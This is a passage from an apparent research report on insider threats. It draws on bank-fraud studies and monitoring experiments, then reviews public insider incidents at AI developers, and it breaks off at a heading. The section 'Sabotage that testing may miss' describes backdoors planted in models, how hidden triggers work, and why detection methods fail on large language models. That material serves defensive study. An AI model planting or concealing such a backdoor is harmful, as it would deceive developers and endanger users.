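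The evidence on ethics training from Dutch banks is less encouraging than that from the American study of licensing exams. Weitzel and Kirchler report that Harms (2018) sent supposed customers with a similar request to advisers at a bank that had run an ethics training programme. Much of the advice was unethical, and the training made no detectable difference. Oaths may also do little to win customers' trust. In a laboratory experiment modelled on financial advice, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) found that an honesty oath was neither sufficient nor necessary for investors to trust an adviser, because investors ultimately relied on experience.

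An AI developer could easily introduce an oath and remind staff of it whenever they request access to model weights. The Dutch study gives some reason to think the reminder would be more useful than the swearing-in ceremony. But the study tested the promise to put customers first, not the promise of confidentiality, which is closer to what a developer would want from its engineers.

### Monitoring waiters and telephone fundraisers

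*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied software that detects theft by restaurant staff. A waiter can take a customer's cash for a drink, delete the drink from the bill and keep the money. The software, called Restaurant Guard, searches till records for such patterns and sends managers a weekly report naming the waiters responsible. It flags only blatant theft, which averaged $108 a week per restaurant.

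The study covers 392 restaurants from five chains. The order in which they got the software depended on where the supplier's installation team happened to be each week. This wasn't random, but it apparently didn't depend on which restaurants had the most theft, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting for it.

New detection software would normally increase recorded thefts by catching a larger share of them. The study avoids this problem because the tills were already recording every transaction before the software arrived, so the researchers could apply the same test for theft to both periods, even though managers had seen the results only for the second. A fall in recorded theft should therefore mean a fall in the kind of theft the test detects.

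Flagged theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The weekly reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by far more, about $2,975 a week or 7%. Either the software stopped a lot of theft that it couldn't identify, or the waiters started selling more. Pierce and colleagues favour the second explanation, because waiters who could no longer steal could make up some of the lost income through tips. Average tips also rose slightly as a percentage of the bill, which suggests better service. A switch to tricks that the software didn't recognise would also have reduced flagged theft, but it would not easily explain the rise in revenue.

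Most of the improvement came from existing staff who changed their behaviour. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely than others to leave after the software was installed, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report to their manager, so dismissals were probably rare. In their 2013 draft, Pierce, Snow and McAfee conclude that misconduct is "primarily a result of managerial policies" rather than individual differences in ethics. In the published version (2015), they say only that misconduct is "not solely" a matter of individual ethics. The study shows that monitoring changes behaviour, but the researchers didn't measure anyone's ethics, so the milder wording is better.

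Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) ran a true experiment on monitoring at a company in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*. Employees phoned people to ask for donations and earned more for reporting more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company called back a sample of the supposed donors to check. The researchers varied how much of this checking employees could see, and separately collected enough information to measure the cheating.

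When monitoring appeared to weaken, many employees invented more pledges, but a substantial share did not. Those who did tended to be the ones who thought the company treated its staff badly. This is some of the best evidence that controls and staff treatment interact. An employer that treats people well may depend less on catching them. However, the company did not assign good and bad treatment at random, and people inclined to cheat may also be inclined to resent their employer.

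### The hidden cost of control

Controls can also do harm. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld had pairs of people play a game as employer and worker. The worker had 120 points and decided how many to give to the employer, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker chose, the employer could set a minimum or leave the decision free.

Workers gave less on average when their employers imposed a low minimum. With a minimum of 10 points, they gave about 17.5, compared with about 23 from workers whose employers set no minimum. A minimum of 20 left the average roughly unchanged, because it forced the least generous workers to give more. Most workers who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their freedom.

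The objection applies when an employer wants more from its staff than it can enforce. A software company can require engineers to be at their desks but can't force them to have good ideas, so counting hours may do more harm than good. The objection applies much less to theft. An AI developer wants its staff to steal no weights, and it can enforce exactly that by requiring two people to approve every copy, without losing any voluntary effort. A rule that covers everyone, including the chief executive, is also less insulting than one aimed at a particular employee.

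Still, a laboratory's security depends partly on what employees choose to do, such as reporting a colleague's odd behaviour or admitting that they left a password in a shared file. If a developer recorded every private message its researchers sent, it might catch a few more rule-breakers but hear about fewer problems. The call-centre findings also suggest that staff who feel distrusted will be readier to take advantage when a control fails.

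Monitoring had no such drawback in the restaurants, where sales and tips went up. But waiters who lose the income from stealing can replace it by working harder for tips. An engineer on a fixed salary has no similar incentive, so an AI developer shouldn't expect monitoring to make its staff more productive.

### Small thefts and rare, serious acts

All of these experiments involve small sums. Participants could gain at most $200 by lying about coin tosses, and the restaurant software caught thefts of a few dollars. Rahwan and colleagues cite growing evidence that the size of the reward makes little difference to honesty. But researchers can't offer participants millions of dollars, as a foreign government might for model weights, and some insiders would have motives other than money.

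The experiments also measure how ordinary employees respond on average. If one employee in 10,000 would steal weights given the chance, a trial with 1,000 employees would have about a 90% chance of including no such person. The trial could find that a reminder makes staff more honest without testing it on anyone dangerous. The few who matter most may respond differently, because a spy has already decided to break the rules and a question about an oath is unlikely to change that.

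Monitoring is more likely to work against such people because it doesn't depend on their conscience. Like compulsory leave, though, it probably works best against repeated offences. A waiter who steals every week will appear in many reports, but a weekly report on a theft of model weights may arrive after the thief has left the country. To stop that theft, a developer would need a control that blocks the copying or raises an alarm within minutes, and none of these experiments tested such a control.

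## Case files and surveys of bank insiders

Experiments can't stage serious fraud, so researchers usually have to study offenders whom employers or the police have caught. Case files contain details that loss records and experiments lack, such as how long an offender had worked for the victim and how the fraud was discovered. But they leave out offenders who were never caught and organisations that had no fraud, so they can't show how common insider fraud is or how much of it a control prevents.

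### Convicted insiders in US finance

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, all from 2005 or later. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, took the cases from the files of the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, and added court records, news reports and interviews with investigators. All but one of the insider cases ended in a guilty verdict or plea. Most of the victims were banks, insurers and other financial firms. Each case had to involve information technology, which ruled out bank tellers who just stole cash.

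The average insider was 39 and had worked for the victim organisation for more than five years before starting the fraud. About two thirds were women, which the researchers think may only reflect who held these jobs. Only six of the 80 cases involved someone in a technical job, and three of those six worked on a helpdesk. In 52 cases the offender used access that the organisation had authorised at some point.

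About half of the insiders whose position the files record were managers, supervisors or bank officers. Their frauds lasted longer and cost more.

| | Managers | Non-managers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 31 | 30 |
| Average duration | 33 months | 18 months |
| Median loss | $200,106 | $112,188 |
| Average loss | $1,502,736 | $287,792 |

The study's summary reports the two medians as averages. The difference matters because a single $28 million case accounts for much of the managers' mean.

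In the 47 cases with enough dates, the fraud ran for almost 32 months on average before the victim detected it. Victims took nearly five more months, on average, to go to law enforcement. Curti and Mihov found an average of only 33 days at large US banks. The two studies may date the start of a fraud differently, but selection probably explains much of the gap. Banks can deal with small, short frauds themselves, while the Secret Service sees the ones that grew large enough to prosecute. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge this bias and warn against generalising from their cases.

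The researchers also conclude that offenders who stole slowly did more damage, though they concede that the correlation isn't clear. Frauds lasting 32 months or more cost about $479,000 on average, compared with $383,000 for shorter ones. The slower offenders took much less per month, so their totals were higher mainly because they had more time.

### Missing controls and how victims found out

The study's evidence on missing controls comes from individual cases, because it doesn't count how many victims lacked each control. A common failure was trusting one person without checking. An accounting firm gave a well-regarded accountant sole charge of two clients' accounts, and she stole from one of them for six years. A lender let a loan processor change the records of her own loans. At one bank, 12 customers complained about missing deposits before anyone investigated. Other victims let staff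 keep access rights from previous jobs, or let managers make exceptions to the rules for themselves.

Cummings and colleagues describe a "trust trap" that could explain why such failures last. An organisation comes to trust an employee after years of loyal service, so it relaxes its checks. It then finds less misconduct and takes that as a reason for still more trust. The idea is plausible, and an AI developer with no recorded incidents should worry about it, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis and did not test it.

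The files record how the victim discovered the fraud in just over half of the cases. Audits found 41% of these. Customer complaints, suspicious colleagues and other non-technical means found 39%, and fraud-monitoring software only 6%. But as the researchers point out, the software may have stopped other frauds before they did any damage, and those would never have reached the Secret Service. Case files therefore understate the value of controls that prevent crimes.

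Only 13 of the 67 insiders are known to have had accomplices, and the accomplices were all colleagues in just one of these cases. Two-person approval might have stopped nearly all the others. But many of these offenders may have acted alone because their employers let them, and some would have looked for a partner under a stricter rule.

### The survey of fraud examiners

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects more recent cases from its members. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each examiner described the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

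| | All industries | Banking and financial services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 2,402 | 439 |
| Median loss | $104,000 | $100,000 |
| Average loss | $1,457,000 | $1,535,000 |
| Median duration | 12 months | 8 months |
| Share discovered through a tip | 43% | 40% |

Tips exposed nearly three times as many frauds as internal audits did. Employees provided 55% of the tips, and almost a third came from customers and suppliers. An AI developer would probably get less help from outsiders, because a bank customer notices when a deposit is missing, but nobody outside the company would miss anything if an engineer copied its model weights.

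Accomplices were much more common than in the Secret Service cases. About half of the frauds involved at least two people, partly because 45% of cases included corruption, such as bribery, which usually requires more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 for people who acted alone and $324,000 for groups of three or more. Because accomplices can approve each other's actions, two-person approval is weakest against some of the most expensive frauds.

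The survey also suggests that vetting would miss most offenders. Employers had run background checks on 64% of them before hiring, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. As far as was known, 85% of the offenders had never been punished by an employer for fraud. Most new misconduct among US financial advisers also came from people with clean records.

ACFE makes the stronger claim that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. Its evidence is that 71% of the employees who gave tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained staff even if training had no effect. Frauds at organisations with training were only about 1.2 times as likely to be exposed by an employee's tip as frauds at organisations without it.

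### Lower losses where controls exist

The examiners also reported which of 18 controls each victim had when the fraud occurred. For every control, the median loss was lower among victims that had it than among those that didn't. The table shows a selection.

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Months to detection, with and without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
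| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 and 18 |
| Data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 and 16 |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 |
| Fraud training for employees | 67% | $85,000 | $141,000 | 12 and 15 |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 and 17 |
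| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 and 12 |

ACFE usually describes these differences as associations, but it also writes that the presence of a control "reduced fraud losses by more than one-third". The survey can't support that, because it covers only frauds that somebody discovered. Suppose that three companies face the same dishonest employees, who would commit three frauds of $200,000 and six of $50,000:

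| Company | Frauds committed | Frauds discovered | Median discovered loss | True total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | 3 large, 6 small | 3 large | $200,000 | $900,000 |
| Hotline | 3 large, 6 small | 3 large, 6 small | $50,000 | $900,000 |
| Hotline and an approval rule that prevents small frauds | 3 large | 3 large | $200,000 | $600,000 |

The hotline seems to cut losses by three quarters, but its only effect is to reveal more small frauds. The third company has the best controls and loses the least, yet its median loss is as high as that of the company with no controls. Asking each examiner for only their largest case should reduce this distortion, but 41% of examiners had investigated five or fewer cases in the two years before the survey.

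Organisations also tend to have several controls at once, and the survey compares median losses for each control without adjusting for the others. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones, and the gap was similar for most other controls. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses by itself, and an organisation without one probably lacks many other controls too.

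The survey does avoid one mistake by asking about controls at the time of the fraud, since 80% of the victims changed their controls afterwards. The victims that made changes had a median loss of $120,000, compared with $50,000 for those that made none. This is better evidence than the bank loss records that organisations tighten controls after losses.

### A rogue trader and a sales scandal

A long investigation can show how an organisation let a fraud happen, whereas surveys reduce each fraud to a few answers. Two banking scandals had nearly opposite causes. At Société Générale, one trader got round the controls, while at Wells Fargo, pressure from management led thousands of employees to break the rules.

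Jérôme Kerviel made unauthorised bets at Société Générale from 2005 until January 2008 and hid them behind fictitious trades. In *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's inspectors put the loss at €4.9 billion. His last position was €49 billion, although his whole desk had a limit of €125 million. The inspectors found no sign that he had stolen money, but the hidden trades raised his official profits and therefore his likely bonus. According to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, he had received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006 and asked for ten times as much for 2007.

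The bank's control staff mostly followed their instructions, but they did not systematically look further when an answer seemed odd. Supervision was worse. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007 and the bank did not replace him until April. In those months the unauthorised positions grew to billions of euros. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading and did not analyse what his traders earned or held. Neither he nor his superiors reacted properly to implausibly high profits, unusual cash movements or questions from a futures exchange.

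The division was also growing very fast. According to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the division's control staff had not kept pace with trading. This fits Frame and colleagues' finding that fast-growing banks have higher operational losses.

Société Générale's account of Kerviel's fraud against it should be treated with some caution. Mediapart reports that the bank could claim a tax rebate of about €2.2 billion only if failings in its own controls had not caused the loss, so it had a reason to emphasise how cunning he was. Its inspectors' criticism of his managers is more credible because it went against that interest.

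Wells Fargo employees opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorisation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* attributes this to aggressive sales policies. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that the bank dismissed 5,300 people over five years for such practices. The board says it learned the number only when regulators announced a $185 million penalty in September 2016.

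Any one of those 5,300 files would have shown a dishonest employee, but the number of them points to the sales policies. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which the independent directors investigated the causes, drew on 100 interviews and criticised the chief executive for being too slow to investigate. The division had its own chief risk officer, whom the board later dismissed for cause along with three other senior managers. This is another reason to distrust measures of risk management that credit a bank for having such a post.

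The two scandals call for different remedies. A more persistent supervisor could have caught Kerviel, but dismissing individual staff at Wells Fargo left their replacements under the same pressure. Similarly, if an AI developer promised bonuses for releasing a model on time and researchers doctored safety tests to meet the deadline, firing them would leave their replacements with the same incentive to cheat.

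### Warning signs without a comparison group

Case files seem to offer a profile of the dishonest employee. ACFE reports that 84% of offenders showed at least one behavioural warning sign, 39% were living beyond their means, and 45% had experienced a problem at work, such as a poor evaluation or being denied a promotion.

An employer can't use these figures to decide whom to suspect, because nobody asked how many honest employees show the same signs. A bank with 10,000 staff might have 20 who are committing fraud. If 39% of those 20 and 5% of the honest staff live beyond their means, about 8 offenders and 499 honest people would fit the description, so fewer than 2% of the bank's suspects would be guilty. Cummings and colleagues say that a warning sign indicates higher risk only if a comparison with non-offenders confirms it, but their study has no such comparison.

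These sources also cannot provide a rate of insider fraud, because the number of cases depends on how many files the researchers selected or how many examiners answered the survey, and neither study measured exposure. The examiners' estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud is an informed guess.

### A survey of bank staff in Ghana

Employees may know about frauds that never reached an investigator. *Employee Fraud in the Banking Sector of Ghana*, by Dadzie-Dennis, Caesar and colleagues, reports a survey of 250 staff at 20 banks, of whom 224 replied. Almost 95% of respondents said they knew someone who had committed bank fraud. The most common types they named were unauthorised withdrawals from customers' accounts and false claims for benefits (20% each). Staff agreed most strongly that lack of supervision gives people an opportunity to commit fraud.

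The survey shows that fraud is familiar to bank staff, including minor kinds that the Secret Service would rarely see. But 95% isn't a rate of fraud, because one well-known offender at each of the 20 banks could explain every positive answer. Respondents could also have been thinking of events from many years earlier.

Staff who rated their bank's controls one point higher scored 0.43 points higher on "fraud", on scales from 1 to 5. If the fraud score measured incidents, this would mean that fraud was more common where staff rated controls more highly. Dadzie-Dennis and colleagues conclude the opposite, that ineffective controls lead to more fraud.

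The score seems to come from questions about whether acts such as stealing cash count as fraud, so it apparently doesn't measure the amount of fraud. Employees who think highly of their bank's controls may take a stricter view of such acts, or they may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Either would produce the correlation, regardless of how much fraud occurs at their banks.

Asmah, Atuilik and Ofori (2019), in *Antecedents and consequences of staff-related fraud in the Ghanaian banking industry*, combined staff interviews with investigation reports from a major Ghanaian bank. They concluded that large loan repayments put employees under pressure to commit fraud, that weak controls in some areas made it easier, and that staff with grievances were especially prone to it. Adding the reports is an improvement on interviews alone because the reports concern actual frauds. But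 testing whether debt or grievance predicts fraud would again require a comparison with honest employees.

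## Insider incidents on record at AI developers

Only a handful of insider incidents at AI developers are on the public record, whereas studies of bank fraud draw on thousands of recorded cases. Only one of the incidents has led to a criminal conviction, and no employee took model weights in any of the best-known cases. Three cases fit the definition of a safety-relevant insider incident, one at the Chinese company ByteDance and two at Elon Musk's company xAI, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the companies.

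### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models. By mid-2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

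His main motive therefore seems to have been to start a business. Whether he also meant to help the Chinese government is disputed. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, found the evidence for this insufficient and threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

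Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. That is no defence to taking them, but it matters when measuring severity. A bank can usually calculate how much money a thief took, whereas the harm from stolen designs depends on what, if anything, somebody later builds with them, and in this case it may be nothing.

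Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, well below the maximum of ten years per count. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), though Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

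The Wire China reports that Google passed what it had learned to the FBI within days, and that officers searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024. That was about 20 months after he started copying. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on a "marketing spree" in China and that similar offenders are seldom so blatant. A more discreet thief might have gone undetected for longer, or might never have become a known case.

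Ding's theft counts as ordinary trade-secret theft, not as a safety-relevant insider incident. The long delay in detecting it is still worrying for a developer with weights to protect, but it doesn't prove that Google would have missed a theft of weights. A large model's weights take up far more storage than 2,000 pages of documents, so copying them should be easier to notice if anyone is watching.

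### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan became an engineer at OpenAI in July 2025. In the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI believes the device was in place from about 28 September 2026, and its staff found it about two days later. Executives used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to attend those meetings or enter the room.

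Security cameras had recorded the employee near the room on several dates. OpenAI says it also used its own AI models to examine the device and trace it to him, according to the Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). The company went to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI also dismissed him.

Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

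His motive, if he did it, is unknown, and the Associated Press notes that the complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. Prosecutors have since alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him for a job on an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a blog post based on WIRED's reporting, describes the messages between them. Prosecutors also say that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. They made these allegations to persuade a judge that he would flee if released. Such a hearing does not decide guilt, and wanting a new job at home does not show that he was a spy.

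Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail, but agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes him as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 25 November they asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December. 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) gives the trial date as January 2027.

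OpenAI says it has "no indications" that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. If that is right, the case falls outside the definition of a safety-relevant insider incident even if a jury convicts him. OpenAI made the statement in the week of the arrest and qualified it with "at this time", so its assessment could change. The company also says it has evidence that he planned to put devices in other parts of the building.

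The case is hard to classify under a definition based on access, because Alfozan's job gave him access to the building but not to the room. He is therefore accused of both abusing and exceeding his authorised access. He still counts as an insider, since a stranger would have found it much harder to get that far.

### xAI's suit against a former engineer

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, alleging that he took confidential information about its chatbot, Grok, before he was due to start at OpenAI. This is a civil claim, which is a weaker basis for counting an incident than a criminal charge because no prosecutor has had to decide that the evidence is good enough.

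A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but only to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time.

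The judge dismissed xAI's revised lawsuit in June. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI can't bring the same claims again (The Next Web, 2026).

These rulings concern what OpenAI did and do not clear Li. Whether he took the information is a matter for the separate case. xAI has a commercial reason to sue besides protecting its secrets, because suing one departing engineer may discourage others from joining a competitor.

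Judging by the public allegations, Li's case resembles Ding's. Both concern confidential information about how a company builds its AI, and neither includes the theft of model weights. If xAI proves its claims, Li's case will count as ordinary trade-secret theft.

### Interference with training at ByteDance

The ByteDance case comes closest to sabotage of training. In October 2024 the company, which owns TikTok, said an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project. It had dismissed the intern that August, and in November it sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

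Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. The company had an interest in playing down the incident in public. But the sum it sought in court, where it had reason to claim as much damage as it could prove, also suggests that the loss was much smaller than rumoured.

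Chinese journalists at the time attributed the interference to a grievance over how the team divided its resources. ByteDance did not explain in its statement how it found the interference or how long it lasted.

If ByteDance's account is right, this was a safety-relevant insider incident, because an insider deliberately tampered with training without permission. The definition doesn't require the model to be dangerous, and by ByteDance's description this one wasn't. The case is evidence only of sabotage that wastes time and money by spoiling a training run, not of the kind that could endanger users by planting a hidden flaw in a finished model.

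### Changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's developer gives it standing instructions, often called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation. In 2025 xAI twice blamed people inside the company for improper changes to Grok's system prompt.

In February, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. xAI reversed it after users complained. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. This is the kind of ethics explanation that the studies of financial advisers tried to test, but it was also convenient for xAI because it put some of the blame on a competitor.

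In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated things. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation on 14 May, which broke company policy. The company didn't name the person or give a motive, but it promised measures to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, which implies that an employee was responsible.

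Both cases fit the definition, because an insider altered a deployed model without permission. The May case is clearer, because in February the employee may have had the right to edit the instructions and only failed to consult anyone, which some people would call poor judgement instead of misconduct. Both acts were also politically slanted and reached a large audience, so they are closer to the concerns about AI developers than a stolen laptop would be.

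Outsiders have to take xAI's word that these changes were unauthorised. A company has good reason to blame a rogue employee, because that is less embarrassing than admitting it chose to make the change. The record also omits any similar change that a developer quietly reversed before users noticed.

### Weights that leaked through outsiders

Model weights have leaked at least twice, though the people who leaked them apparently didn't work for the developers. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

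CISA's broad definition of an insider would cover both leakers, but the narrower one used here does not. A developer's internal controls, such as vetting and audit, do little to constrain a customer's staff, so a developer that gives weights to outsiders also depends on their controls.

These leaks were also much less serious than the theft of a frontier model would be today. Meta was already sharing LLaMA widely with researchers, and Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as old. Still, Meta could only ask websites to remove its files, and could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

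### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

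Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI says three insiders broke confidentiality rules. The researchers say they did their jobs and the company punished them for it. If so, the incident is better evidence of how the company treats its staff than of insider misconduct. Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have had good reasons for talking to an evaluator and still shared something their employer forbids.

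Neither account describes a safety-relevant insider incident, since OpenAI has not accused the three of taking weights or of tampering with or misusing a model. The dispute affects only a wider count that includes breaches of confidentiality, and it is unclear whether that count should include one incident, three or none.

A researcher comparing companies would need to decide in advance how to classify such cases. If the researcher always believed the employer, companies that fire critics would appear to have more dishonest staff, while always believing the employee would let real offenders pass as whistleblowers.

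### Sabotage that testing may miss

Users saw the effects of the changes to Grok. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year programme by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, to find ways of detecting backdoors.

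They found two main approaches to detecting backdoors. One searches a model's weights for statistical oddities. It is quick, but much less effective on large models than on small ones. The other works backwards to find the input that triggers the backdoor. It did better in the programme's tests but needs a lot of computing power. Both approaches are impractical for large language models because these models have so many possible inputs. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is also an unsolved problem.

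The programme also found that models can acquire similar weaknesses by accident. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds because most cows in its training pictures stood on grass. So an investigator who finds a suspicious weakness can't assume that somebody planted it, and the company may well record actual sabotage as an ordinary defect.

The absence of backdoors from the list of insider incidents is poor evidence that nobody has planted one, because the detection rate for this kind of sabotage is probably low, though nobody knows how low. The known cases are probably cruder than a skilled insider's typical attempt.

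### Motives

Bank insiders usually want money, either to solve a private financial problem or, perhaps in Kerviel's case, to earn a bigger bonus. None of the AI cases involves stealing cash, and none of the offenders was reported to be in debt.

Ambition explains more of the AI cases. Ding was starting a company, and xAI accuses Li of taking information before moving to a new job. Prosecutors say Alfozan was discussing a job in Saudi Arabia, but they have not shown that the job was connected to the recording device. Grievance, one of the motives Banerjee and Aarne expected, fits the reports about the ByteDance intern. Ding was seeking Chinese government support for his business, which is different from a foreign state recruiting him to steal.

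Ideology is a possible motive for the changes to Grok. The February change favoured Musk and Trump, and the May change pushed a political claim. Babuschkin attributed the first to a misguided wish to help, and nobody has publicly explained the second.

If ambition is a common motive, treating staff well may prevent less misconduct than it would at a bank. An engineer who wants to found a company isn't necessarily unhappy, and higher pay might not change that plan. The weeks before a resignation would be a sensible time to check what someone has copied, but checking only then might miss earlier theft. Ding downloaded Google's documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, long after he had copied them from Google's network.

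### Access

Most of the accused in the AI cases had technical jobs. Ding, Alfozan and Li were engineers, and the ByteDance intern worked on a technology team. People in technical jobs were rare in Cummings and colleagues' study of financial fraud. AI developers employ a much larger share of engineers than banks do and give them the most valuable access, so this difference doesn't mean that engineers are less honest than bank clerks.

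The AI insiders had also spent less time with their employers than the average in that study, which was more than five years. Ding had been at Google for about three years and Alfozan at OpenAI for about 14 months. But xAI was founded only in 2023, so none of its staff could have been there for five years. Offenders at a young company will have been there only a short time, whether or not length of service is related to honesty.

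Managers were also common in that study, but none of the AI insiders whose jobs are public was a manager. There are at least two possible explanations. Executives at AI developers may behave better, or they may have the power to make an improper act count as authorised. The public cases give no evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Discovery

Tips exposed more of the frauds in ACFE's survey than audits did, but no public account of the AI cases credits a tip from a colleague. Staff found the device at OpenAI, and users noticed the problem with Grok. A colleague's suspicion may have helped expose the other cases without being reported in the press.

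More visible acts were detected sooner. OpenAI found the recording device in about two days, and users noticed the May change to Grok within a day. Ding's copying, which left Google's own files intact, went on for nearly a year, and his home was searched only about 20 months after the copying began. That is far longer than large US banks took on average to discover an internal fraud, but shorter than the average fraud in the Secret Service files.

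One case can't show how long thefts of information usually last, but this is the only theft here with reliable dates. Copying weights would also leave the original untouched, so the fact that people quickly noticed the Grok changes shouldn't reassure a developer that it would quickly notice a theft of weights.

Several bank controls would have been relevant. Two-person approval is well suited to preventing changes like those made to Grok, since one person apparently altered what the chatbot told the public. Limits on access and regular audits might have ended Ding's theft sooner. Compulsory leave would probably have done little in any of these cases, because none seems to have needed the offender's daily attention. These judgements have the same hindsight bias as the bank case files.

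### The count

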